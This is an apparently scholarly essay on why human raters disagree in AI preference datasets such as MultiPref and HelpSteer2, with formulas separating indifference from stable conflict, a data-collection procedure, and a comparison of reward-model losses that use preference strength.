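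An 85% success rate is well above chance, so past verdicts on trade-offs help to predict new ones. But the weights may not be specific to each rater. If nearly everyone in MultiPref puts helpfulness first, a single set of weights for all raters might do just as well. Using more earlier pairs per rater did not reduce the error rate, which was 8% with one pair and 17% with up to eight, although the sets of newly decided judgments also changed.

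*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* also applies the approach to HUMAINE, where Petrova and colleagues asked raters for an overall winner and about four qualities (task performance; communication style; interaction; and trust, ethics and safety). The weight-free rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted 0.9% of the overall preferences it could be checked against. Pan and colleagues then assumed that each quality has a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. Any three qualities then outweigh the fourth, so the rule can also decide three-against-one conflicts. It still can't decide a comparison in which two qualities favour one model, one favours the other and the fourth is tied, because the two could weigh 0.2 each and the one 0.4, which would make the models equal.

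The assumption added 756 decisions, raising coverage to 80.5%. Participants had named an overall winner in 723 of these, and their choice differed from the rule's result in 28, or 3.9%. So people seldom chose a model that lost on three of the four qualities. But HUMAINE can't show whether two people would weight the qualities differently when judging the same conversation, because each participant had a separate conversation.

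*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) instead fits weights by regression, using a separate logistic regression for each of seven raters to predict the overall preference from that rater's judgments on several qualities. The weights differed between raters, and the paper concludes that raters often disagree because they prioritise different qualities, for instance narrative clarity over emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, judgments on the quality that best matched the overall preference agreed with it at a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83, which rules out random answering.

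The two analyses have different purposes, although this result seems to conflict with the MultiPref result. Pan and colleagues' main comparison excludes the trade-offs needed to estimate weights, whereas the regressions are designed to estimate them. But a regression can't reliably separate the effects of two qualities that usually go together. A halo effect can also produce a large weight for whichever quality a rater most readily scores to match their overall verdict.

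The weights raters give to attributes may depend on the prompt as well as the rater. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people rewarded length in AI responses more, and relevance to the prompt less, in conversations about controversial topics. Two raters could therefore appear to have different weights only because they judged different prompts. Weights estimated from participants' first ratings predicted only 54.8% of their later choices between two responses from the same model, compared with 50% for guessing.

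Asking raters for their weights is simpler, but their answers may not describe how they choose. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) asked participants which qualities they valued in general, how well a model had done on each quality, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. General priorities were not highly correlated with either the performance ratings or the influence ratings. For factuality, fluency and helpfulness, participants who said the model had done well also tended to say that the quality had influenced their choice. Some participants may have been rating performance a second time when asked about influence, so a designer who wants weights should be cautious about using the influence ratings.

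### Equal scores and unequal preferences

Attribute scores can also fail to show a preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a combined preference for one response. Preferences and scores otherwise matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores.

The five attribute scores can miss a reason for preferring one response. In an example from the guidelines, two accounts of photosynthesis are both correct, but one lists the stages and the effects of light, while the other explains them in three short paragraphs. The model answer is that the first is slightly better, mainly for its style and formatting. Formatting was third in the priority order for preferences but was not one of the five attributes, so two responses could have the same five scores and still differ in a way that raters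 were told to reward.

Part of the 45.5% may come from the way the votes were combined. If three raters have no preference and each picks one of the two "slightly better" answers at random, all three will match a quarter of the time, which counts as a preference. Otherwise, the average rounds to zero. With five raters, the rule that keeps the closest three votes always produces a preference, as in the earlier coin-toss example. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 raters per response, so if each response had either three or five, about a fifth had five. If pairs with equal scores had the same mix, random votes alone would produce a "consistent" preference in about 40% of them.

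The rule that ties go to the shorter answer would raise the figure further. Some raters wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal, even though the form made them choose. The 45.5% is therefore a poor measure of how many real preferences the scores missed.

Other evidence also suggests that the stated preferences contain information the attribute scores miss. A reward model trained on them scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with about 92.9% for one trained on preferences that Wang and colleagues inferred from the scores. The gap is small, though, and could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. A firmer test would be to give the equal-score pairs to new raters and let them choose a tie. If they mostly chose the same response as the original raters, the preference would be real, and their reasons might show which attribute was missing.

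### Attributes for length, style and safety

A set of attribute ratings can omit the attribute that matters most. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey of people's priorities had not asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for a similar increase in lists and headings. These are averages, so a minority may have preferred short answers.

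To show conflict over length, a collection needs a description of length, which a computer can provide by counting words, and a separate question about what the rater wanted. HelpSteer's verbosity score measures length against what the prompt calls for, so two raters who give the 356-word answer a 2 and a 4 probably expected different amounts of detail. A follow-up question could ask whether the rater would have liked the answer shorter, longer or as it is. If Carla and Dev both rate its verbosity 4 but only Dev wants it shorter, they describe the answer the same way but have different tastes.

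Style needs several separate ratings, because a rater may like a response's tone and dislike its bullet points. HelpSteer's complexity score covers only how advanced the language is. HUMAINE's "communication style" is too broad, because it combines language, tone, personality and level of detail, so two people can disagree on it for unrelated reasons. Separate questions on formatting, tone and technical level would show which of these they disagree about.

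Raters' written reasons from a pilot can help a designer choose which attributes to include. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a language model classified 61% of justifications as discussing correctness, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Only about 6% mentioned qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues attribute this low figure to their guidance that raters focus on substance, so it doesn't show that users are indifferent to tone. A pilot meant to find conflicts over style should leave such guidance out.

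Asking raters for one reason per choice takes less work than collecting a full set of ratings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had raters say whether they chose a response because it was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful, or for some other reason. The link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). A single reason also can't show a trade-off. Dev would tick "more concise", and the data wouldn't show that Dev found the long answer more complete.

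For safety, HelpSteer2's pass-or-fail question is too coarse to locate much disagreement. A response fails if it promotes violence or if it contains a curse word, so two raters who give different answers may disagree about what the response says or about whether swearing matters. MultiPref's harmlessness comparison records degrees, but it doesn't separate the harm a response might do from the help it withholds. People who disagree about a refusal often disagree about how to weigh the two, so raters should judge them separately.

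The choice of pairs to compare matters as much as the choice of questions, because we can see how raters weigh attributes only when the attributes conflict. In HUMAINE, most participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety, and that quality alone opposed the other three in just 238 comparisons. Subtracting Pan and colleagues' published totals suggests that participants sided with it in 14 of 225 such cases with an overall winner, or 6%. When one of the other qualities opposed the remaining three, participants sided with it in 14 of 498 cases, or 3%. Some people may give extra weight to trust, ethics and safety, but 14 cases are too few to say much about who they are.

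A designer can create the missing conflicts by editing answers. For example, the long necklace answer could be cut to half its length while keeping every factor on its list, so that the original and the edited version differ in little except concision. A second version could be shortened by removing half of the factors, which would make it more concise but less complete than the original. Giving both pairs to the same raters would show who prefers shorter text when no content is lost and who still prefers it when content is removed.

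## Telling indifference from conflict in a dataset

Attribute scores and edited answers can help explain a rater's choice, but only if that choice was settled. A rater who picked one of the necklace answers at random can still tick "more concise" afterwards. The most direct way to check whether a choice was settled is a repeat judgment, in which the same rater judges the same pair again later.

### Why one forced vote per rater is not enough

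Suppose raters must choose between responses A and B, and rater i chooses A with probability p_i. This probability is near 0.5 for an indifferent rater and near 0 or 1 for a rater with a firm preference. Let m be the average of p_i over everyone who might have judged the pair.

Now draw two of these people at random. Both choose A with probability m × m, and both choose B with probability (1 − m) × (1 − m), so

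P(two raters agree) = m² + (1 − m)².

This formula depends only on the average, m. If m is 0.5, two raters agree half the time, whether every rater picks at random or half always choose A and half always choose B. Adding raters who each vote once makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't show how p_i varies around m, because each new vote goes to A with probability m in both populations.

A repeat judgment depends on that variation. Rater i gives the same answer twice with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)². Averaged over raters, p_i² comes to m² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p_i, and (1 − p_i)² comes to (1 − m)² + Var(p). Therefore

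P(a rater agrees with their own earlier answer) = m² + (1 − m)² + 2Var(p).

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives 2Var(p). If everyone picks at random, raters agree with themselves half the time, no more often than with others, and the variance is 0. With two equal, firm camps, raters always agree with themselves, and the variance is 0.25.

Suppose raters agree with themselves 90% of the time and with each other 60% of the time. The variance is (0.90 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.15. Its maximum, reached when every p_i is 0 or 1, is m(1 − m), which is 0.20 when raters agree with each other 60% of the time. The variance is therefore three quarters of its maximum. Two raters disagree 40% of the time. Wavering accounts for 10 percentage points of this, since raters also disagree with themselves 10% of the time, and stable differences between people account for the other 30.

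The same subtraction works for a whole dataset if an analyst averages both rates over the same pairs. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, forced choices gave 70% agreement whether raters were indifferent on 60 of the pairs or split into two camps on them. In a second round, the indifferent raters would match their own earlier answers on 70% of all pairs, while the raters in opposed camps would match theirs on 100%.

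### Memory and habit

The formula assumes that a rater judges the pair afresh each time, but a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. Suppose all raters have the same p_i, so there is no conflict, and they agree with each other 60% of the time. If they answer half of the repeats from memory, they agree with themselves 80% of the time (half of the repeats match automatically, and 60% of the others match). The formula then gives a variance of 0.10, and half of the disagreement looks like stable differences between raters.

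Raters' habit of favoring one side can distort the results even more. Suppose nobody has a preference, but half of the raters always click the response on the left and half always click the one on the right. If the responses stay in the same places for both rounds, the results look exactly like two camps with firm preferences. If the software always swaps them for the second round, every rater picks a different response the second time, and the estimated variance is −0.25, even though a true variance can't be negative. Choosing the sides at random each time, separately for each rater, gives the correct answer of zero.

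Errors also occur in the opposite direction. For example, a rater who changed their mind between the two rounds looks the same as one who was guessing.

When a dataset has no repeats, patterns across different pairs can serve as weaker evidence. A rater who picks the shorter response in 45 of 50 pairs that differ mainly in length is probably not choosing at random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) takes a similar approach, splitting variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between labelers, and the tendency of particular pairs of labelers to agree or differ. In its case study, the lasting differences and the relations between labelers mattered more than ambiguous items. MultiPref suits this kind of analysis better than HelpSteer2 because its 189 raters judged about 225 examples each, compared with about 75 each in HelpSteer2. But a pattern across pairs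 may also come from a habit, such as always choosing the longer text without reading it.

### What each cause predicts

Having raters judge the same item more than once separates stable answers from unstable ones, but raters can also disagree consistently because they read the prompt differently or because one of them keeps missing the same mistake. Ties, strength labels and attribute ratings help narrow down the cause.

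| Cause of the split | If raters can declare a tie | Strength labels | Attribute ratings | Second forced choice, sides random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Mostly ties | Weak | Few differences, or ones the rater does not care about | Same about half the time |
| Near tie | Ties and scattered votes | Weak | Small differences in either direction | Same a little over half the time |
| Indecision | Ties, or "cannot decide" if offered | Weak or "unsure" | Large differences that offset each other | Often changes |
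| Different tastes | Few ties | Firm on both sides | Similar scores, opposite verdicts | Usually the same |
| Different perceptions of the text | Few ties | Firm on both sides | Different scores | Usually the same, unless the rater looks more closely |
| Different readings of the prompt or question | Few ties | Firm on both sides | Different scores, especially for helpfulness | Usually the same, until someone clarifies the wording |
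| Carelessness | Depends on the rater's habits | Any | Scores that do not fit the text | Same about half the time |

These are tendencies, and raters' thresholds, the guidelines or an easy tie button can upset them.

Four raters' answers to a single pair show how much an analyst can learn from the table. Here, +2 means that a MultiPref rater judged A significantly better, +1 means A is slightly better, 0 means a tie, and −1 and −2 mean B is slightly or significantly better, respectively.

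With [0, 0, 0, 0], every rater chose a tie, so there is no visible conflict, but the ties could have any of the meanings discussed earlier. Repeating the question doesn't help much, because indifferent, undecided and careless raters could all press "tie" again.

The votes [+1, −1, +1, −1] could come from four people guessing about a near tie or from two pairs of people with opposing tastes, mild but lasting. Asking the same four people again is a very useful way to tell which. If they are all guessing at random, there is only a 1 in 16 chance that all four will repeat their first answers, whereas people with lasting tastes usually will.

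Ratings of [+2, +2, −2, −2] suggest conflicting preferences, but two of the raters may have accepted a false claim that the other two spotted, or the prompt may have two sensible readings. Both explanations remain possible even if all four raters repeat their votes. Attribute scores can show whether the two sides see the same things in the text, and giving the raters a fact check or a clearer prompt can show whether they still disagree once the misunderstanding is resolved.

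A lone dissenter, as in [+2, +2, +2, −2], may belong to a real minority or may have made a mistake. If everyone prefers A but each rater has a 5% chance of voting for B by mistake, exactly one of four raters will dissent on 17% of pairs. If a quarter of people prefer B and nobody makes mistakes, this will happen on 42% of pairs. A single dissent is thus only about two and a half times as likely when there is a real minority, so if pairs without a minority are more than two and a half times as common as pairs with one, most single dissents are mistakes. Asking the dissenter again is much more informative, because a rater who voted for B by mistake will do so again only 5% of the time.

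The first three sets of votes all average zero. The fourth averages +1, the same average that four raters would produce if they all slightly preferred A. If a dataset includes only averages, readers cannot tell these cases apart.

### Counting disagreements and reading their causes

Using individual votes, Zhang and colleagues found opposite preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Preferences were significant on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

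The 39% and 24% figures exclude pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, such as [0, 0, 0, 0] and [+1, −1, +1, −1]. They include both even splits like [+2, +2, −2, −2] and lone dissents like [+2, +2, +2, −2], even when the dissenter has only a slight preference.

Ordinary mistakes could produce numbers of this size. If everyone prefers A but each rater has a 10% chance of choosing B by mistake, four raters will split on 34% of pairs. If each rater has a 3% chance of voting strongly for the wrong response, strong preferences will appear on both sides in about 11% of pairs, assuming that someone else votes strongly for the right one. Real error rates may be lower, and many pairs have no right answer, but we can't tell from the counts alone how much of the disagreement is conflict.

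Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on the causes of disagreement instead. They developed their full list of ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset.

| Cause assigned by the researchers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
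| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so a typical pair has more than one suspected cause. Some of the prompts in MultiPref come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals and safety matter more in MultiPref.

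From this analysis, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", and that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of them. Their examples are persuasive. One user asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and readers would probably differ on which poem they preferred.

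But the causes are still the researchers' own inferences. Three authors coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check their consistency. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a strict test that counted only identical sets of causes as agreement. A statistic that also counts partial overlap was somewhat higher, at 0.68 and 0.62.

The categories are a bigger problem. The "errors" category covers the language model's mistakes, such as invented facts. No category covers a rater who skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button, and a researcher couldn't detect either from the two responses. The 14% and 24% are therefore not estimates of how often raters make mistakes.

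There is also no comparison group. Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for a reason people disagreed will usually find one. Researchers could code a sample of unanimous pairs without knowing the votes. If verbosity could have divided raters in 15% of those pairs, the 38% for diverging pairs would be good evidence that length matters, but if the figure were 35%, the evidence would be very weak.

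The study makes a good case that differences in taste and interpretation are common. It doesn't establish that they outnumber slips and guesses, because it doesn't test whether any rater would vote the same way again.

### Evidence that raters are inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that many recorded preferences may not be preferences. They compared each person's scores on near-duplicate prompts and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 (36%) were inconsistent.

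A careful rater may have good reason to score similar but not identical items differently, and this objection applies especially to the PRISM figure. Of the 136 inconsistent comparisons, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In more than half of the cases, then, the person was scoring two different responses and may have liked one better.

A wider search of PRISM in an appendix to the paper has the same weakness. Scores were inconsistent in 54–55% of comparisons, whether the search required a prompt similarity of 0.6 or identical prompts. If prompt similarity makes no difference, the score gaps probably reflect differences between the responses.

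Ghafouri and colleagues partly answer the objection. For PRISM, they narrowed the 136 cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They judged that 25 of these showed no real opinion, including all 18 cases with generic content such as greetings. These are real reversals by individual raters, but cases selected for their large gaps can't show how common reversals are.

PluriHarms divides the seven pairs of prompts into three that make the same request in different words and four that differ in some relevant way, such as the age of a potential victim. The researchers expected different scores on those four pairs, which account for more than half of the 673 comparisons. On the three equivalent pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to one request for a way around a nuclear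 reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. Raters gave the first reactor prompt an average of 80 and the second 65. Random inconsistency would not shift ratings in one direction like this, so some raters may have seen a real difference in danger, or the wording may have influenced them. By contrast, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that any difference in wording could arguably matter, and that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

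They found that filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But "consistent" has a different meaning here. A consistent rater is one whose scores vary little across prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a serious one can therefore count as less consistent than a rater who gives 80 to both.

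The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them would change some verdicts even if they all held stable, more permissive views. In the appendix's simulation, which drew five raters per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The choice of raters therefore affects verdicts, but it would also do so if the raters were in genuine conflict.

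### Studies that repeat identical comparisons

Better evidence comes from studies that show people the same choice again. The most detailed ones concern moral decisions, not chatbot responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In their second study, the 52 people analysed took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, among 60 in total. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' sides and changed the order of their details.

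People almost always agreed with each other on three of the six, and their own answers to those three were at least 99% stable. They disagreed on the other three. "Stability" means the share of a person's answers that match their more common choice, and it is higher than the rate of self-agreement in the formula above. Someone who chooses the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable, but two of their answers match only about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

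The published means and standard deviations are enough for a rough estimate of self-agreement, and the formula then gives the variance. The first two columns below are published results, and the others are estimates based on them.

| Split between the two patients | Average stability | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% and 47% | 86.4% | 80% | 50% | 0.15 of a possible 0.25 |
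| 63% and 37% | 85.8% | 78% | 53% | 0.12 of a possible 0.23 |
| 72% and 28% | 87.9% | 82% | 60% | 0.11 of a possible 0.20 |

In all three cases, stable differences account for a little over half of the disagreement between people, and wavering accounts for the rest. People agreed with themselves far more often than with each other, which is clear evidence of conflict. But an analyst who treated every opposing vote as a lasting difference in values would overstate the conflict by more than two thirds. Self-agreement may also be inflated because people remembered their earlier answers, in which case the true share of conflict is even lower.

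Near ties and indecision seem to explain the wavering better than haste or carelessness. On the most evenly divided comparison, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail. On the divisive comparisons, people answered less consistently when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal.

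*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable when seven of a patient's eight details favoured the same choice, and less stable when the details favoured different choices.

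Some of these people seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer details in later sessions, while others varied without any clear direction. Statistical models fitted to a person's answers in two sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of view but not a lapse of attention. They repeated questions both within and between sessions, which can help to separate the two. People who contradict themselves within an hour are probably wavering, whereas a further drop in self-agreement over several days suggests that some have changed their minds.

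There is much less direct evidence about chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

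This pattern supports the idea that strong labels are more stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. The 68% figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points. The other 32% are not all reversals, because the scale had an "about the same" option and moving to it counted as a failure to repeat the preference. Each participant judged answers to their own queries, so there is no second rater to compare them with and the formula doesn't apply.

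Still, the researchers had chosen these pairs for their substantial differences, and about a quarter of the "much better" preferences no longer held after three days. If MultiPref's raters changed their minds as often, many of its lone dissents would disappear in a second round.

### A procedure for a new collection

A project can build these checks in from the start at little extra cost.

1. **Record individual answers.** Ask for an overall preference with a strength scale, and offer separate answers for "no preference", "cannot decide" and "both bad". Keep each rater's anonymous ID, the side on which each response appeared and the time taken. Without these records, nobody can do the later steps.

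2. **Include pairs with a known answer.** Pairs with one clearly better response reveal inattention, and the light rewordings described earlier show how often raters invent a preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) mixed repeat and catch items into a study of 90 pairs of responses, and its eight raters needed only about an hour each.

3. **Choose the pairs to repeat at random, before seeing any votes.** It is tempting to repeat only the pairs on which raters split, but this biases the result. Suppose four raters choose at random and the project keeps only the 2–2 splits. Two different raters then match in only a third of cases, while each rater still matches their own earlier answer half the time, so the formula reports conflict where there is none. If a project can afford to study only disputed pairs, it should collect two new answers from each rater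 and leave the original votes out of the calculation.

4. **Repeat about 200 pairs, with two of the four raters judging each one again.** This gives 400 repeat judgments, or 1% of the votes in a collection of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. If self-agreement is around 75%, the margin of error is about 4 points, or somewhat more because the same people contribute several answers. Judging the reliability of individual raters takes far more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. For HelpSteer2's raters, who averaged about 75 examples, 15 repeats would be a fifth of their work.

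5. **Wait a few days and choose the sides at random again.** Hide the earlier answers, and mix the repeats with new pairs. For a light check within one session, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 20 other items between the two judgments, and for a thorough one, a delay of one to two weeks. A longer delay weakens memory but gives people more time to change their minds.

6. **Compare disagreement between raters with disagreement within raters.** For forced choices, use the variance formula. If raters can declare ties, people who use the tie button at different rates will look stably different even if they have the same tastes, so it is better to count how often two answers name opposite winners. Two equal and firm camps oppose each other half the time and never contradict themselves. Indifferent raters who declare a tie half the time and otherwise choose at random name opposite winners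 12.5% of the time, both between raters and within them.

7. **Investigate the pairs on which the opposition is stable.** Ask the raters on both sides to score the relevant attributes and to say how they understood the prompt. Check any disputed facts, clarify the wording and ask for the overall preference once more. A split that remains among people who agree about the facts and the question is good evidence of conflict.

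8. **Report the figures before and after any filtering.** These should include the tie rate, agreement between raters, self-agreement, the delay between rounds, and the number of raters and repeated pairs, with margins of error that allow for several answers from one person. It also helps to break self-agreement down by strength label. A low score on close pairs is a poor reason to remove a rater, since the careful participants in the kidney studies wavered on close pairs too. Errors on the clear pairs from step 2 are a better one.

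## Keeping disagreement information when training a reward model

Collecting individual votes achieves little if the developer merges them before training. Most reward models learn from one label per pair, so the developer has to decide how to combine the votes into a single label.

On MultiPref's scale, the raters of the necklace answers vote [+2, +2, −2, −2], where +2 favours the long answer. The raters of a second pair, two polite replies to "Thanks!", vote [0, 0, 0, 0].

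| What the developer does | [+2, +2, −2, −2] | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the majority vote | No majority, so a coin toss or no label | "Tie", which Bradley–Terry can't use |
| Averages the votes | 0 | 0 |
| Discards pairs that average zero | Pair gone | Pair gone |
| Trains on every vote separately | Two wins for each response | No wins for either |

Majority voting distinguishes the two pairs only until the developer resolves the 2–2 split with a coin flip. The label then records the long answer as a clear winner or a clear loser. On a 3–1 split, the majority label leaves out the dissenting rater's vote.

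HelpSteer2-Preference averaged votes and also discarded some pairs. It removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest votes were more than 2 points apart, then dropped pairs with an average of zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

Together, the two rules remove every pair whose retained votes favor different responses. The only opposing votes within 2 points of each other are −1 and +1, and the average of any mix of the two rounds to zero.

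### Losses that use preference strength

The surviving labels still differ in strength, and several training methods make use of that. Training adjusts the scores to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Write d for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d), which ignores how strong the preference was. There are four common alternatives:

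- **Margin:** −log σ(d − m). Llama 2 used this loss, with a larger m for stronger labels. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels, and a smaller set running from 1 to 0.
- **Scaled:** −m · log σ(d). Wang and colleagues introduced this loss in HelpSteer2-Preference, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3. It has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times.
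- **Soft label:** −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d). The developer treats a strong label as, say, a 95% chance that the chosen response is better, and a weak label as a 65% chance.
- **Ordinal likelihood:** −log[σ(t_(k+1) − d) − σ(t_k − d)]. This is the threshold model that Afsharrad and colleagues use, where t_k and t_(k+1) are the lower and upper limits of the range for the rater's label. Training learns the limits along with the scores, so the developer doesn't have to choose m or p.

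In Llama 2, the margin came from a single rater's label, so it doesn't show whether a second rater would agree. Lambert describes the margin as a difference between two annotators' ratings, which could suggest that it records disagreement.

To compare the losses, suppose the chosen response is already 2 points ahead. The table gives the slope of each loss with its sign reversed, so training widens the gap if the number is positive and narrows it if the number is negative. The margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the soft labels are 75% and 95%, and the thresholds are 0, 1.5 and 3.

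| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" | Gap at which a "slightly better" pair settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.12 | +0.12 | None |
| Margin | +0.27 | +0.73 | None |
| Scaled | +0.12 | +0.36 | None |
| Soft label | −0.13 | +0.07 | 1.10 |
| Ordinal likelihood | −0.50 | +0.73 | 0.75 |

With a margin or a scaled loss, training on even a slight preference keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards, though less strongly than training on a strong preference. Soft labels and the ordinal likelihood narrow the gap when it is too large for the label, such as 2 points for "slightly better". For the strongest label, the ordinal likelihood gives the same loss as the margin method with m set to the highest threshold, so the two differ only on weaker labels.

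Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores already put every training pair in the right range, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the ordinal likelihood's loss. Both can then grow without limit, so the researchers add a penalty for large thresholds.

### What strength added on benchmarks

In Meta's test, margins slightly improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. The large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs by 1.6 points but lowered it slightly on pairs with the weakest label. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta said could be a problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then dropped the margin because the improvement shrank as the data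 grew, and that it filtered out pairs with similar responses.

Wang and colleagues compared three of the losses on the same HelpSteer2-Preference data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. A refined version of the last model reached 94.1 and led the public ranking in October 2024.

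Those scores are now out of date, and they were never evidence about rater disagreement. After filtering, the training data contained no pairs on which raters disagreed about the winner, and every RewardBench task has one response marked as correct. The comparison shows that preference strength can help a model rank responses when people agree about which is better.

Afsharrad and colleagues later tested the ordinal likelihood against the three older ways of using preference strength. They trained three smaller base models separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which gives six settings, and scored the trained models on RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The table averages their published scores over the six settings.

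| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The ordinal likelihood does better on average but not in every comparison. The symmetric version came first in seven of the 12 comparisons, counting the two other ordinal versions that the researchers tried. The scaled loss came first in both RewardBench comparisons that used the Mistral base model. All runs used one random seed, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

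A separate comparison with the plain loss appears to show a larger improvement. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and their average size, meaning how much higher the model scored the wrong response, fell by 87%. The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also keeps scores small, and nothing comparable limits the plain model's scores. A fair comparison would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical score gap.

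### One score for two camps

All these methods give each response a single score. If a developer trains on every vote for the necklace pair, the opposing votes cancel out, and every loss above is smallest when the two responses have equal scores. The two polite replies would naturally have equal scores too.

Using preference strength can make matters worse when raters split unevenly. With votes of [+2, +2, +2, −2], the plain loss settles at a gap of 1.10, which correctly implies that 75% of raters prefer the first response. With a margin of 3 on the strongest label, the gap settles at about 3.7, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability of 98% and so barely reflects the quarter of raters who disagreed. The ordinal likelihood would do the same if its top threshold stayed at 3, although training could lower the threshold to fit such splits better.

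A different side effect of the scaled loss is that one strong preference can cancel out several mild ones. If three raters find one response slightly better, with a weight of 1 each, and a fourth finds the other much better, with a weight of 3, the two responses get equal scores. Some developers may want a strong preference to outweigh several mild ones, but this weighting assumes that one rater's "much better" expresses a preference three times as strong as another's "slightly better".

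Zhang and colleagues tested whether single-score models can at least flag a divisive pair by giving its responses similar scores. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once on majority labels and once on every vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The task was to distinguish pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite responses from pairs on which they agreed.

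The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that the model gives a randomly drawn diverging pair a smaller score gap than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Two large public reward models | 0.400 and 0.494 | Not tested |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
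| Distribution over five scores | Not tested | 0.648 |

None of the single-score models beat guessing at finding the pairs that divided raters. Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry model less confident on all kinds of pairs, which doesn't help to find the divisive ones. Its average probability for the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a preference, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were ties.

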